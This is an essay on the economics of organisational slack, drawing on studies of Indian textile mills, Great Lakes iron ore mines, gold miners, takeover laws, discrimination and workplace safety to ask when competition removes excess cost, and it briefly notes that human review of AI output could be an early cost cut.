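The mills had obvious room for improvement. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, they used 19% of their manpower to check and mend cloth. The study covered only 17 firms, but the researchers followed them closely from 2008 to 2011.

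Consultants diagnosed the problems in both groups but helped only the treatment plants carry out the recommendations. The Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues trials of business support, reports that plants that received only the diagnosis typically didn't adopt the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings, formal monitoring and clearly defined roles.

In the treatment plants, quality defects fell by about a third and inventory by about a sixth, while output rose by 9.4%. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011) had estimated the productivity gain at 11% in a working paper of the same name, so the exact figure depends on the analysis.

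A plant that gets 17% more output from the same inputs uses 14.5% less input per unit of output. But many productivity measures leave out purchased materials such as yarn. If the 17% gain applies only to labour and machinery, and these are half of a mill's costs, the mill's total cost per unit falls by about 7%.

The owners could have bought the same consulting. PEDL (2017), a research programme on firms in poorer countries, estimates that it cost around $250,000 per firm and raised a typical firm's profit by $325,000 in the first year. At those figures, an owner who bought it would have recovered the cost in about nine months.

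Bloom and colleagues concluded that the owners hadn't acted mainly because they lacked information. Some had not heard of a practice or didn't believe it would be profitable in their own mill. The control plants had received a diagnosis, but it wasn't enough to get them to adopt the harder practices. An owner can evidently know that a mill should hold daily quality meetings without knowing how to run them or being convinced that they are worth the trouble.

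Stigler could reply that the missing knowledge was an input with a price of $250,000. That price would account for most of the first year's gain, but not for gains in later years. Leibenstein, who blamed weak motivation for similar results in factories in the 1950s and 1960s, would have to explain why owners who kept the profits were not motivated to earn more.

Competition had not closed the badly run mills because the well-run ones couldn't easily expand. Bloom and colleagues attribute this difficulty to limits on managers' time. The treated firms opened more plants within three years, which suggests that better management eased those limits.

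Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the firms nine years after the experiment (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). The plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they still used many more than the control plants. Two of the most common reasons were that the manager had left and that the directors had no time for the practice.

The Innovation Growth Lab also reports that the treated plants had cut their workforce by about a quarter and raised the number of looms per employee by 26.7%. Looms per employee is a narrower measure than the 17% and leaves out materials and cloth quality, but the increase suggests that some of the benefit lasted.

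Many of the practices spread to other plants in the same firm, but few spread to the other firms in the study. Firms were therefore slow to copy each other's methods, even profitable ones that had been in use nearby for nine years.

### What else can explain the spread

The experiment shows that some plants could cut their costs substantially, but the gap between plants in official statistics may not all be waste, because part of it has several other possible explanations.

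Errors in the data may explain some of the measured spread between plants. Many plants leave questions unanswered, and the Census Bureau fills in the missing figures with methods designed to give accurate totals, not an accurate spread. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies suggesting that this makes the plants look more alike than they are. But mistakes in the answers that plants do give make the plants look less alike.

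In *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)*, Rotemberg and White (2021) compared what US plants originally reported with the cleaned data that most researchers use. Inputs, output and productivity varied much more across plants in the original reports. They also calculated allocative efficiency, which is higher when inputs go to the plants that can make the best use of them. Even after they removed extreme values, it was about 5 times as high in the cleaned data as in the original data for 2002 and 2007, and 50 times as high for 2012. The cleaning must have corrected some real mistakes and may also have removed some real differences, but nobody knows the exact proportions.

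Differences in price can also look like differences in productivity. The statistics measure a plant's output by its revenue, adjusted for the average change in its industry's prices. Suppose two plants each make 1,000 saw blades from the same inputs. One sells them for 10 each and the other for 12, because its blades last longer. The second plant will look 20% more productive, even if the first wastes nothing.

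Prices can also hide a real difference in cost. If a third plant makes 1,250 blades from the same inputs and sells them for 8 each, it earns 10,000, the same as the first plant. Measured by revenue, the two look equally productive, although the third makes 25% more blades. Accounting for prices could therefore narrow or widen the measured gap. In industries with nearly identical products, large gaps remain when researchers account for each plant's own prices, so differences in price and quality can't fully explain them.

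Some inputs are missing or poorly measured. An experienced machinist's hour counts the same as a trainee's, and the official measure leaves out rented equipment and intangible assets such as software and designs. Cunningham and colleagues report that a plant's productivity is strongly correlated with the skills and tasks of its workers. This supports Stigler's point about unmeasured inputs but doesn't show how much of the productivity gap those inputs explain.

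Adjustment costs can make a well-run plant look wasteful for a while. If its orders fall by 20% for a year, it may keep all its staff and machines because replacing them later would cost more than keeping them. Its measured productivity drops by 20% in the meantime. Cunningham and colleagues cite Asker and co-authors (2014), who use such costs to explain patterns of dispersion.

The gaps grow in recessions, as this explanation predicts, but only slightly. In the official data, the log difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles averages 0.52, and it rises by about 0.01 when unemployment rises by one percentage point. This comparison captures only part of the effect, because some plants lose orders while others gain them even in ordinary years.

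Obstacles to growth, such as a lack of credit or a restrictive licence, can also keep productivity differences in place. Without them, a plant that earns more from each unit of input would expand, and its price would fall until it earned no more than the others. Hsieh and Klenow (2009) linked productivity dispersion in Chinese and Indian manufacturing to distortions of this kind. The resulting loss to the country may be large, but it is allocative inefficiency, since moving a loan from one firm to another could raise national output without either firm removing any waste.

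Differences in location, size and age explain very little of the spread in productivity among plants in the same industry. Cunningham and colleagues found that each accounts for less than 1% of the variation in total factor productivity.

### A range for competitive industries

To estimate excess cost from the spread, we need a standard that an ordinary plant could plausibly reach. The plant at the 75th percentile is a more cautious choice than the best plant in the industry. If productivity is spread evenly around the middle, the median plant is halfway between the 25th and 75th percentiles in logarithms. In the average US industry in 2021, with large plants counted more heavily, the gap between those percentiles was 0.489, which would put the median plant about 0.245 below the 75th percentile. Its unit cost would fall by about 22% if it caught up.

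Only part of that is waste. Suppose waste accounts for half of the variance in log productivity and is unrelated to the other causes. The spread is proportional to the square root of the variance, so the gap due to waste is 71% of the measured gap, and the possible saving falls from 22% to 16%. The table shows the same calculation for other shares. The low-spread industry has the tenth-smallest spread of the 86, with a difference of 0.277 between the 75th and 25th percentiles.

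| Share of the variance that is waste | Possible saving, average industry | Possible saving, low-spread industry |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22% | 13% |
| Half | 16% | 9% |
| A quarter | 12% | 7% |
| A tenth | 7% | 4% |

The second column is more relevant to competitive industries, because Syverson found smaller spreads where customers can switch easily. It is an imperfect guide, since an industry can also have a small spread because all its plants use the same equipment.

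Excess cost plausibly makes up roughly 5% to 15% of the actual unit cost of a typical firm in a competitive manufacturing industry. The lower end fits an industry where the spread between firms is small and waste explains little of it, and the upper end allows for an average industry where waste explains nearly half the spread. The saving in the Indian mills was similar, somewhere between 7% and 14.5% depending on what the productivity measure covers, but those mills were poorly managed by international standards and faced weak pressure from better-run rivals. The 20% average from frontier studies is higher, probably partly because it includes differences in quality and unmeasured inputs.

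The range depends on a judgement about how much of the variance is waste, and no study cited here has measured that directly. Someone who accepts Stigler's view could argue for a figure near zero. Leibenstein could argue for more than 15%, because comparisons between plants miss any waste that the whole industry shares. The example firm's excess is 15 out of a cost of 95, or about 16%, which is slightly above the range.

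Excess cost is harder to measure outside manufacturing. The Census Bureau's *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity (DiSP)* now also covers retail, but only for output per hour. A shop with self-service tills can have high output per hour but also high total costs, so those figures can't be converted into excess cost in the same way. The series doesn't cover banks, insurers or software companies.

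## What firms cut when competition or losses increase

Estimates of excess cost describe an industry at one moment, so they don't show whether a firm under pressure would cut the excess or go out of business. To learn that, researchers have to follow the same firms or plants as their circumstances change. The clearest case comes from iron mining in the 1980s.

### Iron ore around the Great Lakes

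For nearly a century, steelmakers around the Great Lakes bought their iron ore from mines in the region, mainly in Minnesota, Michigan and Canada, because foreign ore cost too much to ship. *What Determines Productivity?* (Schmitz, 2005) describes what happened to the mines when this protection suddenly weakened.

A local mine could charge no more in Chicago than the price at which Brazilian ore would arrive there. In 1994, a ton of Brazilian pellets, a processed form of ore, sold for $38.03 in Europe, including $6.50 for ocean freight, so the seller received $31.53 at the dock in Brazil. Freight to Chicago was $24.35, so sending the ore there was worthwhile only if the price was above $55.88. A Great Lakes mine could therefore have much higher costs than a Brazilian one and still keep its customers.

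Steel production in the United States and Europe then collapsed between 1979 and 1982. Brazilian ore lost much of its market, and its dock price fell by more than 25% from 1982 to 1984. At the 1994 freight rate, a 25% fall in the dock price would lower the ceiling in Chicago from $55.88 to $48. Schmitz cites an industry estimate that Brazilian pellets would have cost over 20% more than local ones in Chicago in the late 1970s, and over 20% less by the early 1980s.

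Output at Minnesota's pellet mines had already fallen by about half. Owners closed all eight for a time while they considered shutting them for good, and two stayed closed for years. Output per hour had shown little trend in the 1970s but rose rapidly after 1983.

| Year | Rise in output per hour since 1980 | Share from gains within mines | Share from hours moving between open mines | Share from closures |
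|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 13.6% | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| 1984 | 55.1% | 93% | 7% | 0% |
| 1985 | 67.9% | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| 1986 | 77.5% | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| 1987 | 121.5% | 77% | 17% | 6% |
| 1995 | 119.9% | 101% | −1% | 0% |

The last three columns separate improvement from selection. Suppose two mines use the same number of hours, and one produces 4 tons an hour while the other produces 2, so the average is 3. If the weaker mine closes and its hours move to the better one, the average rises to 4 although nobody works differently. If both mines instead double their output per hour, the average rises to 6, and all of the increase comes from within the mines.

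In Minnesota, gains within mines accounted for at least 73% of the increase in every year up to 1995, and closures accounted for at most 7%. Fear of closure probably changed the surviving mines, but only a few mines had to close for the whole industry to improve.

Output per hour rose by only 13.6% in the first three years of the slump, and most of the gain came in the next four. Similarly, total factor productivity in Canada's mines fell by 14% between 1981 and 1983, but at its peak later in the decade it was 48% above the 1981 level. At that peak, the mines used about a third less input per ton than in 1981. That saving is far more than the 5% to 15% of excess cost that seems plausible in a competitive manufacturing industry, but these mines had faced no outside competition for generations.

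### The rules the mines dropped

Most of the gain came from changes in how people worked. Before the crisis, the mines strictly separated running a machine from repairing it. Operators could not replace a fuse, tighten a bolt or help the repair crew when it arrived. Repair workers were divided into nearly 30 job classifications, and each worker did only the jobs in his own. A welder might have to wait for a pipefitter to finish something the welder could have done himself.

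Because of these rules, the mines needed extra repair staff, and machines stood still while workers waited for each other. The furnaces that bake the pellets run at 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit, and turning them off briefly saves no energy, so the mines kept paying for fuel during stoppages.

The fuel figures support this explanation. Mines can switch off many electric machines during a stoppage but not the furnaces, so fewer stoppages should save furnace fuel but little electricity. Between 1982 and 1987, US mines increased output by 45% but used only about 3% more furnace fuel and over 15% less vehicle fuel. Their electricity use grew slightly faster than output.

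At Minntac, the largest mine in Minnesota, repair workers worked 50% to 55% of all hours before the crisis and about 28% afterwards. They accounted for more than three-quarters of the reduction in employment. Management estimated that it needed two fewer repair workers for every five operators who could do simple repairs, but the union argued that the company was understating the job losses. Minntac also began having the next truck driver take over at the truck. Drivers had previously traveled to a fixed meeting point to change shifts, which could leave their trucks idle for 15 to 30 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

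Schmitz checked several other explanations. New equipment can't explain much, because investment was at a record low relative to output. The workforce was hardly more skilled. Most of the surviving mines were producing as much in the late 1980s as in 1980, so they hadn't become more productive by working only their best deposits. Mines in Brazil and Australia saw few productivity gains in the same years, which makes a worldwide advance in technology an unlikely explanation.

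Differences between mines support the same conclusion. One Minnesota mine reopened without a union in 1990 and probably loosened its rules more than the others. Within a few years, its output per hour was about four times its 1980 level, compared with three times or less elsewhere.

The Robe River mine in Australia changed its work rules without a crisis. New owners replaced the senior managers and in July 1986 abruptly announced new work practices. The union leadership and the regional government resisted, but management won on most points within a few months. Over the next five years, production rose by about 75% and output per hour tripled. Other Australian mines kept their work rules for many more years. Robe River is only one mine, but its experience suggests that owners willing to face such resistance can remove excess cost even when competition doesn't force them to.

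### Why the rules had lasted

Competition among the local mines had not threatened the rules, because all the mines had similar rules and none was at a disadvantage. A new mine had to open where the ore was and deal with the same union and towns. When Inland Steel opened one in the late 1970s, it had essentially the same union contract and taxes as the others.

Stigler might say that the workers were taking part of their pay as idle time. Schmitz thinks this explains little, because the rules also wasted money by keeping machinery idle, and workers who only wanted an easier day had no reason to do that.

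He suggests instead that the people involved couldn't agree on how to share the savings, or didn't trust each other to keep an agreement. Suppose a rule costs a mine 10 million a year and protects jobs worth 4 million a year to the repair workers. The mine could pay them 6 million a year to give up the rule, and both sides would gain. But the workers would lose their jobs at once, while the payments would depend on a promise that the company might break in a bad year. The towns could also raise taxes on ore and take part of the savings.

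A case at General Electric shows why workers may be wary of offering savings. Kerschbamer and Tournas (2003) describe how the company threatened to move half of its Bloomington plant's production to Mexico. The plant promised $40 million in savings, but General Electric said this fell short of its goal and moved the production anyway. A Louisville plant facing a similar threat also offered large savings, and it kept its production. Both plants offered these savings only after the threat, although promises made to save jobs may overstate what a plant can deliver.

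Greenwood and Weiss (2013), in *Mining Surplus*, formally model the iron ore case. In their account, businesses and unions shared the surplus from mining while competition was weak, and unions received part of their share through work rules. Cheap foreign ore destroyed much of that surplus. With less to share and their jobs in danger, workers had less reason to defend the rules, and many voluntarily changed their habits before any contract required it.

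The mines were protected from foreign ore for a century, which is sometimes misdescribed as a century of waste. Minnesota's pellet industry dates only from the late 1950s, and its output per hour was flat for a decade before the crisis. The case still supports the idea that a firm can carry a large excess cost for many years and eliminate most of it within four or five.

Weaker competitive pressure had smaller effects. Foreign competition also hurt the US steel industry in the 1980s, but few people doubted that the industry would survive in some form. Steelmakers adopted much more new technology than iron ore mines did, yet output per hour rose by only 63% in steel between 1980 and 1988, compared with 103% in iron ore. In the car industry, restrictive rules lasted longest in plants that made large cars and trucks, which faced less competition from imports.

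Even in iron ore, the crisis left some waste in place. The National mine in Minnesota survived the 1980s but nearly shut again in 1993. New owners bought it on condition that the work rules change once more, and its productivity jumped within two years. Cyert and March's theory would predict the remaining waste, since a firm stops searching for savings once it can meet its target.

### Closing weak plants or changing the ones that stay

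Eight mines in one crisis are a narrow basis for a general claim about surviving firms. The sample for ready-mixed concrete is much larger, with over 5,000 US plants in each manufacturing census. Concrete isn't shipped far, so each plant competes mainly with its neighbours, and plants with more competition nearby tend to be more productive. Syverson attributed this to dense markets driving out the weakest plants. *Why is Productivity Correlated with Competition?* (Backus 2020) tests that explanation against the possibility that competition makes the remaining plants more productive.

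The two explanations imply different costs at the best plants. Suppose five plants have unit costs of 70, 80, 90, 100 and 110, for an average of 90. If competition closes the two most expensive, the average falls to 80, but the best plant's cost is still 70. If competition instead leads every plant to cut its unit cost by 10, the average also falls to 80, but the best plant's cost falls to 60. Researchers can therefore compare plants at every level of productivity to see where markets differ.

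Backus used this method and two others. He measured how far business shifted from less productive to more productive plants, and he modelled which plants close, to correct for those missing from the data. None of the three tests showed stronger selection in more competitive markets, and all suggested that productivity responds directly to competition.

This supports the finding from iron ore, with two reservations. Backus could not use the records of about a third of concrete plants, which are so small that they don't fill in the full census form. If competition closes mainly tiny plants, his data would miss some of those closures. He also names specialization, along with management, as a possible reason for the direct effect. A plant in a busy market might have enough customers to concentrate on one kind of concrete, which would lower its costs without removing any waste.

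Closures mattered more in Canadian gold mining. *Productivity Trends in the Gold Mining Industry in Canada* reports that the real price of gold fell steadily through the 1990s and reduced the profits of mines on poor sites. The least productive mines closed, which raised the industry's average productivity.

Gold mining differs from the iron ore case because a mine with little gold in its rock has high costs however well people run it. Competition mainly closes plants whose high costs come from something managers can't change, but when the costs come from habits and agreements, it mainly changes how the plants are run. Managers can also change a practice that the firm has chosen, so a firm is more likely to drop it than to close because of it.

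Even a mine with high costs may stay open for a long time. Moel and Tufano tracked 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997 in *When are real options exercised?*. Whether a mine was open depended on the price of gold and the mine's own costs, but mines also tended to stay as they were, open or closed. Closing and reopening a mine costs money, so an owner who expects the gold price to recover may prefer to run it at a loss for a while.

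### Gold companies in good times

Gold mining is useful for studying slack because no company produces enough to affect the world price, so when the price rises, every gold company gets richer through no effort of its own. In *Do Investors Forecast Fat Firms?*, Borenstein and Farrell (1999) used gold mining companies to test whether firms waste more as they get richer.

The test depends on how the value of a well-run company should respond to the gold price. Suppose a company owns two mines with a million ounces each, and extracting the gold costs $300 an ounce at one and $450 at the other. At a gold price of $400, only the cheaper mine is worth running, and the company is worth $100 million. At $500, both are worth running, and the company is worth $250 million. At $600, it is worth $450 million. The first $100 increase adds $150 million and the second adds $200 million. The gains never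 shrink as the price rises, because the company can always keep running the same mines and may earn more by opening another.

Now suppose the managers waste nothing when gold is at $400, $20 million at $500 and $120 million at $600. The shareholders' stake is then worth $100 million, $230 million and $330 million, so the first $100 rise in the gold price adds $130 million and the second adds $100 million. If share prices respond less to gold when gold is already expensive, investors may be expecting this kind of waste.

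Borenstein and Farrell compared weekly share values with gold prices for 17 North American companies between 1977 and 1997. For 12 of them, the estimated effect of the gold price on share value weakened as gold became more expensive, and the weakening was statistically significant for eight. Only one company had a statistically significant increase. Across all 17, an extra dollar on the gold price added 12.3% less to the companies' value when gold was at about $482 an ounce than when it was at $411. If waste is the only reason, companies were wasting at least 12.3% of each additional dollar at the higher price.

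The researchers considered many other explanations for the pattern, including taxes, debt, royalties and sales of gold in advance at a fixed price. Two companies that probably sold little or no gold in advance showed the same pattern as the rest. But the result is less clear when the calculation includes the price of silver, which many gold mines also produce, because only four companies then show a significantly weaker response. The test also measures investors' expectations rather than the companies' actual spending.

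Borenstein and Farrell asked gold-mining managers where the waste might be, and the most likely answer was exploration. Managers believed that a company had to replace all the gold it extracted, and several said that high prices led companies into unpromising exploration projects. Outsiders can't easily recognize a bad exploration project, because even a good one may find nothing. Wages, by contrast, didn't seem to change noticeably with the price of gold.

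Gold producers' priorities changed quickly when the gold price fell. *Challenges Facing The Gold Producing Industry* (le Roux) half-jokingly lists the phrases that producers liked to use in their reports, which included "poised for growth" in January 1997 and "pleased to report lower costs" by June. The Northern Miner's *Gold industry transforms* describes a similar change among US producers in 1997 and 1998, from building up new reserves to cutting costs and buying reserves that were cheap to mine.

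Some of the savings came from better engineering. The Northern Miner reports that Barrick, one of the largest producers, saved $1 million on heating at one of its mines by redesigning part of the processing plant. Barrick also built lighter beds for its 190-ton trucks, so that each could carry 14 more tons. These savings may have been available for years, but the company had to invent new designs to get them, so they reflect both technical progress and the removal of waste.

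### When owners lose their power to remove managers

Pressure can also come from the threat of a takeover, because a buyer who thinks a firm is badly run may replace its managers. In the 1980s, many US states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. These laws apply to firms incorporated in the state, wherever their factories are, so researchers can compare neighbouring plants whose owners had different protection. This comparison shows what firms add when pressure falls, the reverse of the iron ore experiment.

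Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Is There Discretion in Wage Setting?*, found that annual wages rose by 1% to 2%, or about $500, at firms the laws protected. Data on individual plants later showed that the increase was largest for white-collar staff. Protected firms also closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profits declined. Managers who wanted to build empires would have opened more plants, so many seem to have preferred a quiet life, like the manager in the earlier example who wouldn't merge two departments.

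After the laws, profit as a percentage of assets fell by 1.5 percentage points in the most concentrated fifth of industries, where a few firms had most of the sales. In the least concentrated fifth it fell by only 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Wages, overheads and the cost of other inputs rose only in industries with weak competition. Competition therefore seems to have stopped managers from adding costs, although this doesn't show that the firms had no excess cost to begin with.

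The strength of these results depends on whether the laws actually protected managers from hostile bids. Legal scholars have argued that managers already had other ways to block a bid, so the laws changed little. Finance researchers who re-examined the question in 2018 accepted that many published results came from ignoring firms' other defences and legal circumstances, but they did not accept that the laws had no effect. Until researchers can separate the effect of the laws from that of the other defences, the contrast between industries is suggestive, but weaker evidence than the mines' records of hours and tons.

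### What goes first

Firms in trouble may cut spending they need before spending they could do without. When the iron ore crisis began, the mines cut back on long-term preventive maintenance and on clearing new areas for mining. Both cuts raise output per hour for a few years, but then a mine has to resume the work to stay open. The changes to the repair rules saved much more, but they came later.

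Managers probably cut maintenance first because they could postpone it on their own, whereas changing the rules required cooperation from the workforce and sometimes an arbitrator. Few people also defend maintenance in a bad year, since the breakdowns it prevents would come later. Human review of AI output could be cut early for the same reasons if management can reassign the reviewers freely.

Iron ore workers and the towns around the mines also lost income, because the mines cut nominal wages and the towns lowered their tax on each ton of ore. Existing union contracts protected seniority, so most of the people who left were junior employees, who were not necessarily the ones whose work the mines could best do without.

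Office and supervisory staff were vulnerable in US industry more generally. Surges in import competition and changes in corporate control reduced the number of employees outside production in the 1980s, and investors came to welcome announcements of white-collar layoffs. These were cuts to what researchers call absorbed slack.

Gold companies cut spending on future production again when the price fell after 2011. The full cost of producing an ounce fell by 23%, according to a 2014 report in the Lincoln Daily News. The companies probably had waste to cut, because annual capital spending at the ten largest had grown sevenfold between 2000 and 2013 while their output fell by 10%, though poorer ore may explain part of that. But an analyst at Citi compared the cuts with those that miners had made between 1996 and 2001, which he blamed for the companies' failure to benefit when the gold price recovered.

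## Costly practices that owners or staff want to keep: discrimination, safety and surplus crew

The repair rules in the iron mines had built up over decades, and even their defenders were trying to protect jobs, not the rules themselves. Other costs exist because somebody wants the practice itself. An owner may pay to indulge a prejudice, or a manager may want a safer plant than the law requires. Human oversight of AI would be a cost of this kind wherever it doesn't pay for itself, so it matters whether somebody wanting to keep a practice protects it from competition.

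### Paying for a prejudice

In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), the economist Gary Becker treated prejudice as something an employer pays for. An employer who dislikes hiring women acts as if their wage, w, were higher than it is:

wage as the employer sees it = w × (1 + d)

Here d measures the strength of the employer's prejudice. Suppose men earn 25 an hour and equally productive women earn 20. To an employer with d = 0.3, a woman seems to cost 26, so he hires men. To an employer with d = 0.2, she seems to cost 24, so he hires women despite his prejudice.

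The first employer pays 5 more per hour than he has to. His wage bill is a quarter higher than that of a rival who hires only women, and if wages are 40% of the rival's costs, his total cost is 10% higher. Becker argued that such employers earn less and should lose business to competitors who don't share their prejudice.

However, as unprejudiced firms take market share, they hire more women, which raises women's wages and shrinks the prejudiced firms' cost disadvantage. When women earn 23 an hour, the all-male firm's total cost is about 3.8% above its rival's, and at 25 its prejudice costs nothing. Competition could therefore end the wage gap and still leave some firms that hire no women, as long as enough other employers hire them.

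An owner can also pay for a prejudice with his own money. Suppose he has 1 million invested in his firm and could earn 50,000 a year on it elsewhere. If he accepts 20,000 a year from the firm so that he can discriminate, he is spending 30,000 a year on that preference. Stigler would have treated it like any other preference. Nobody can force the owner to stop while he accepts the lower income, though a buyer without the prejudice would value the firm more than he does. A hired manager has less freedom because the money belongs to shareholders, who may not share his prejudice.

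Becker's prediction applies to prejudiced employers. If customers will pay more to deal with men, discrimination is profitable and competition favors firms that practice it.

### Banks and start-ups

US banking offers a test because regulation limited banks' entry into new markets until the mid-1970s, which protected them from competition. States lifted these limits at different times over the next 25 years. In *The Division of Spoils*, Black and Strahan (2001) asked whether protected banks had shared their extra profits with staff, and whether men had received more than their share.

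After deregulation, men's wages in banking fell by about 12% and women's by 3%, so women's pay rose by about 10% relative to men's. The difference between the two falls, about 9% of men's earlier pay, looks like a bonus that banks could afford only while regulation kept competitors out.

The result fits Becker's argument, but average wages can also fall because highly paid men leave or banks change the jobs they offer. Competition reduced the favouritism by taking away the profits that paid for it, and the result doesn't show which banks survived.

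Bank deregulation also affected employers outside banking, because it made it easier for new firms to start up. Levine, Levkov and Rubinstein, in *Bank Deregulation and Racial Inequality in America*, found that Black workers' wages rose relative to others' as new firms entered and competed for labour. An established employer could remain prejudiced and still have to pay more, because the workers it undervalued could now find jobs elsewhere.

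The best test of the effect on survival itself comes from Austria. Weber and Zulehner (2014), in *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, used records that link firms to their employees to follow start-ups. They treated a low share of women relative to the industry average as a sign of prejudice. An earlier version of the study (Weber and Zulehner, 2009) found that start-ups with the lowest shares closed about 18 months sooner than those with a median share.

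*Competition and gender prejudice* (2014) found that stronger competition in an industry made firms prejudiced against women close sooner. The prejudiced firms that survived hired more women over time.

The share of women is an indirect measure of prejudice. A founder who recruits only among his friends may hire few women and also run the firm badly in other ways, so that it would close early for reasons unrelated to the wage bill. Firms with the highest shares of women survived no longer than firms with a median share. This is consistent with Becker if the median firm was already indifferent between men and women, but it also means that hiring more women didn't generally extend a firm's life.

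### Scruples under competition

Becker's argument appeals to people who dislike discrimination, because competition penalizes employers who discriminate. The same mechanism also penalizes employers whose expensive preferences are admirable. Shleifer (2004) makes this point in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* with five examples: child labour, corruption, very high executive pay, manipulated company earnings and the commercial activities of universities.

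Shleifer assumes that owners value ethical conduct and that it is a normal good, meaning that people buy more of it as they get richer. Suppose a shoe manufacturer would give up at most a tenth of his income to avoid employing children, and that refusing costs him 20,000 a year. With an income of 300,000, he would give up as much as 30,000, so he refuses. Then a competitor hires children and cuts its prices, and his income drops to 150,000. He would now give up at most 15,000, so he hires children too, even though his values haven't changed and his firm was never close to failing.

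Bribes can lower a firm's costs or raise them, and Shleifer expects competition to spread the kind that lowers them. An importer who bribes an official to waive a tariff saves money and can undercut honest competitors, and neither he nor the official has any reason to report it. A bribe for a permit that the firm was entitled to anyway raises its costs, so the firm has a reason to complain.

Shleifer doubts that firms with better conduct will eventually be able to charge more, as some economists argue. Most people who want cheap shoes don't care who made them, and a subcontractor that waits for their tastes to change may go out of business first. Persuasion works better on firms with profits to spare. Protesters can influence Nike, which earns extra money from its name, more easily than an unknown factory with no margin. He also thinks governments will often fail to stop a practice that cuts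 costs, particularly where enforcement is weak.

He is more hopeful about the long run, because competition makes societies richer, and people in richer societies are willing to pay more for ethical conduct. This does little to help a practice survive the next few years.

Shleifer's examples illustrate a theory and don't measure how often it holds. Thanassoulis (2023), in *Competition and Misconduct*, finds exceptions in a formal model. Markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by specializing in a niche, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction in the people who would carry it out. So a practice may be harder to drop if dropping it feels like harming somebody than if it feels like adjusting a budget.

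### Safety when money is short

Unlike prejudice and scruples, safety usually brings the firm some return, because accidents stop production, frighten customers and lead to lawsuits. If firms still cut safety when they are short of money, a partial return isn't enough to protect a practice.

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) examined 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Rose compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (profit before interest and taxes as a share of revenue) in the previous year. An accident also reduces profit, so using the previous year's margin avoids confusing cause with effect. She also accounted for the length of flights, foreign routes and flying in Alaska, where the accident rate was about three and a half times as high.

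A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the data, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an average airline in the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The link was even stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. Fixed differences in management, which might affect both profits and safety, are therefore a poor explanation.

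The effect came mainly from smaller airlines, with no clear link at the largest. The contrast was sharper for incidents, which are hazards that didn't end in serious damage or injury. At small airlines, one extra percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, while at the largest, higher profits went with more reports. Airlines choose what to report, so these figures are less reliable than the accident counts. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that federal inspectors may give them less room to cut safety.

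Accident risk did not rise after the US government deregulated airlines in 1978, although competition increased. Rose's results therefore suggest that the danger comes from particular firms being short of money, rather than from competition itself.

By contrast, a later study by Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, as summarized by Brigham Young University (BYU), found that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident was 7% less likely for every 10% by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal. Cyert and March's theory of targets could explain this. A manager just short of a target can reach it by postponing some training, but one far below it can't, and one far above it doesn't need to.

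### Cash, debt and injuries at work

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) covers more than 25,000 US workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by a typical amount relative to its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the next year. Injuries that kept people off work rose by 6.5%, so the increase wasn't limited to minor injuries.

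Debt and injuries could rise together for other reasons. A fast-growing company, for instance, might borrow heavily and also employ many beginners. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004, the US government let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- When credit dried up in 2007 and 2008, companies whose debts happened to fall due had to find the money to repay them.
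- Rising oil prices gave oil companies more cash to spend on their workplaces outside the oil business.

Injuries generally fell where companies gained cash and rose where they lost it. A typical increase in cash flow reduced the injury rate by roughly 8% to 12%. The oil test is the weakest, with only 150 workplaces owned by 19 companies. But the three events affected different companies, so a single hidden cause is unlikely to explain all the results.

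Owners would apparently have gained from more safety. Company value was 6.1% lower where the injury rate was higher by a typical amount, although badly run companies may have both more injuries and lower share prices. Cohn and Wardlaw argue that a company short of cash may turn down even a profitable safety project, because it must spend the money now, while the benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure.

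Even the cost is hard to measure, since companies generally don't track what they spend on safety. One drilling company, Patterson-UTI, estimated that training and safety improvements cost it $150 million from 2001 to 2010, or 7% of its total income. Cohn and Wardlaw also cite the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 employees. The US Chemical Safety Board blamed the explosion partly on a decision not to replace a worn valve, and attributed that decision to pressure to cut costs.

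An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found the opposite, that firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that its sample was small and that it counted violations found by inspectors, not injuries. A firm that cuts training can cause injuries without breaking any rule.

### When the firm is busy

*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that US metal mines had substantially more injuries and broke more safety rules when world metal prices rose. If a lack of money made workplaces dangerous, one would expect a boom to make them safer.

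When the price of ore rises, time spent on safety costs more. Suppose a mine stops for an hour to check its roof and loses 100 tons of ore. At a profit of 50 a ton the check costs 5,000, and at 150 a ton it costs 15,000, so a manager has more reason to skip it when the mine is most profitable. But when mines received more cash without any change in the value of an hour's production, injuries fell. In metal mining, the higher value of lost production usually affected safety more than the extra cash did.

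Whether a boom makes a workplace safer thus depends partly on whether safety work interrupts production. A firm is most likely to drop a practice that needs only money when it is short of cash. If the practice also slows production, the firm may drop it even when business is good and it has cash to spare.

### When safety and output rise together

At some firms, safety work keeps production going. From the late 1990s, about half of US nuclear plants passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Hausman (2014) compared these plants with those that remained under price regulation and found that their safety records were, if anything, better after the change, although critics had feared that the new owners would neglect safety for profit.

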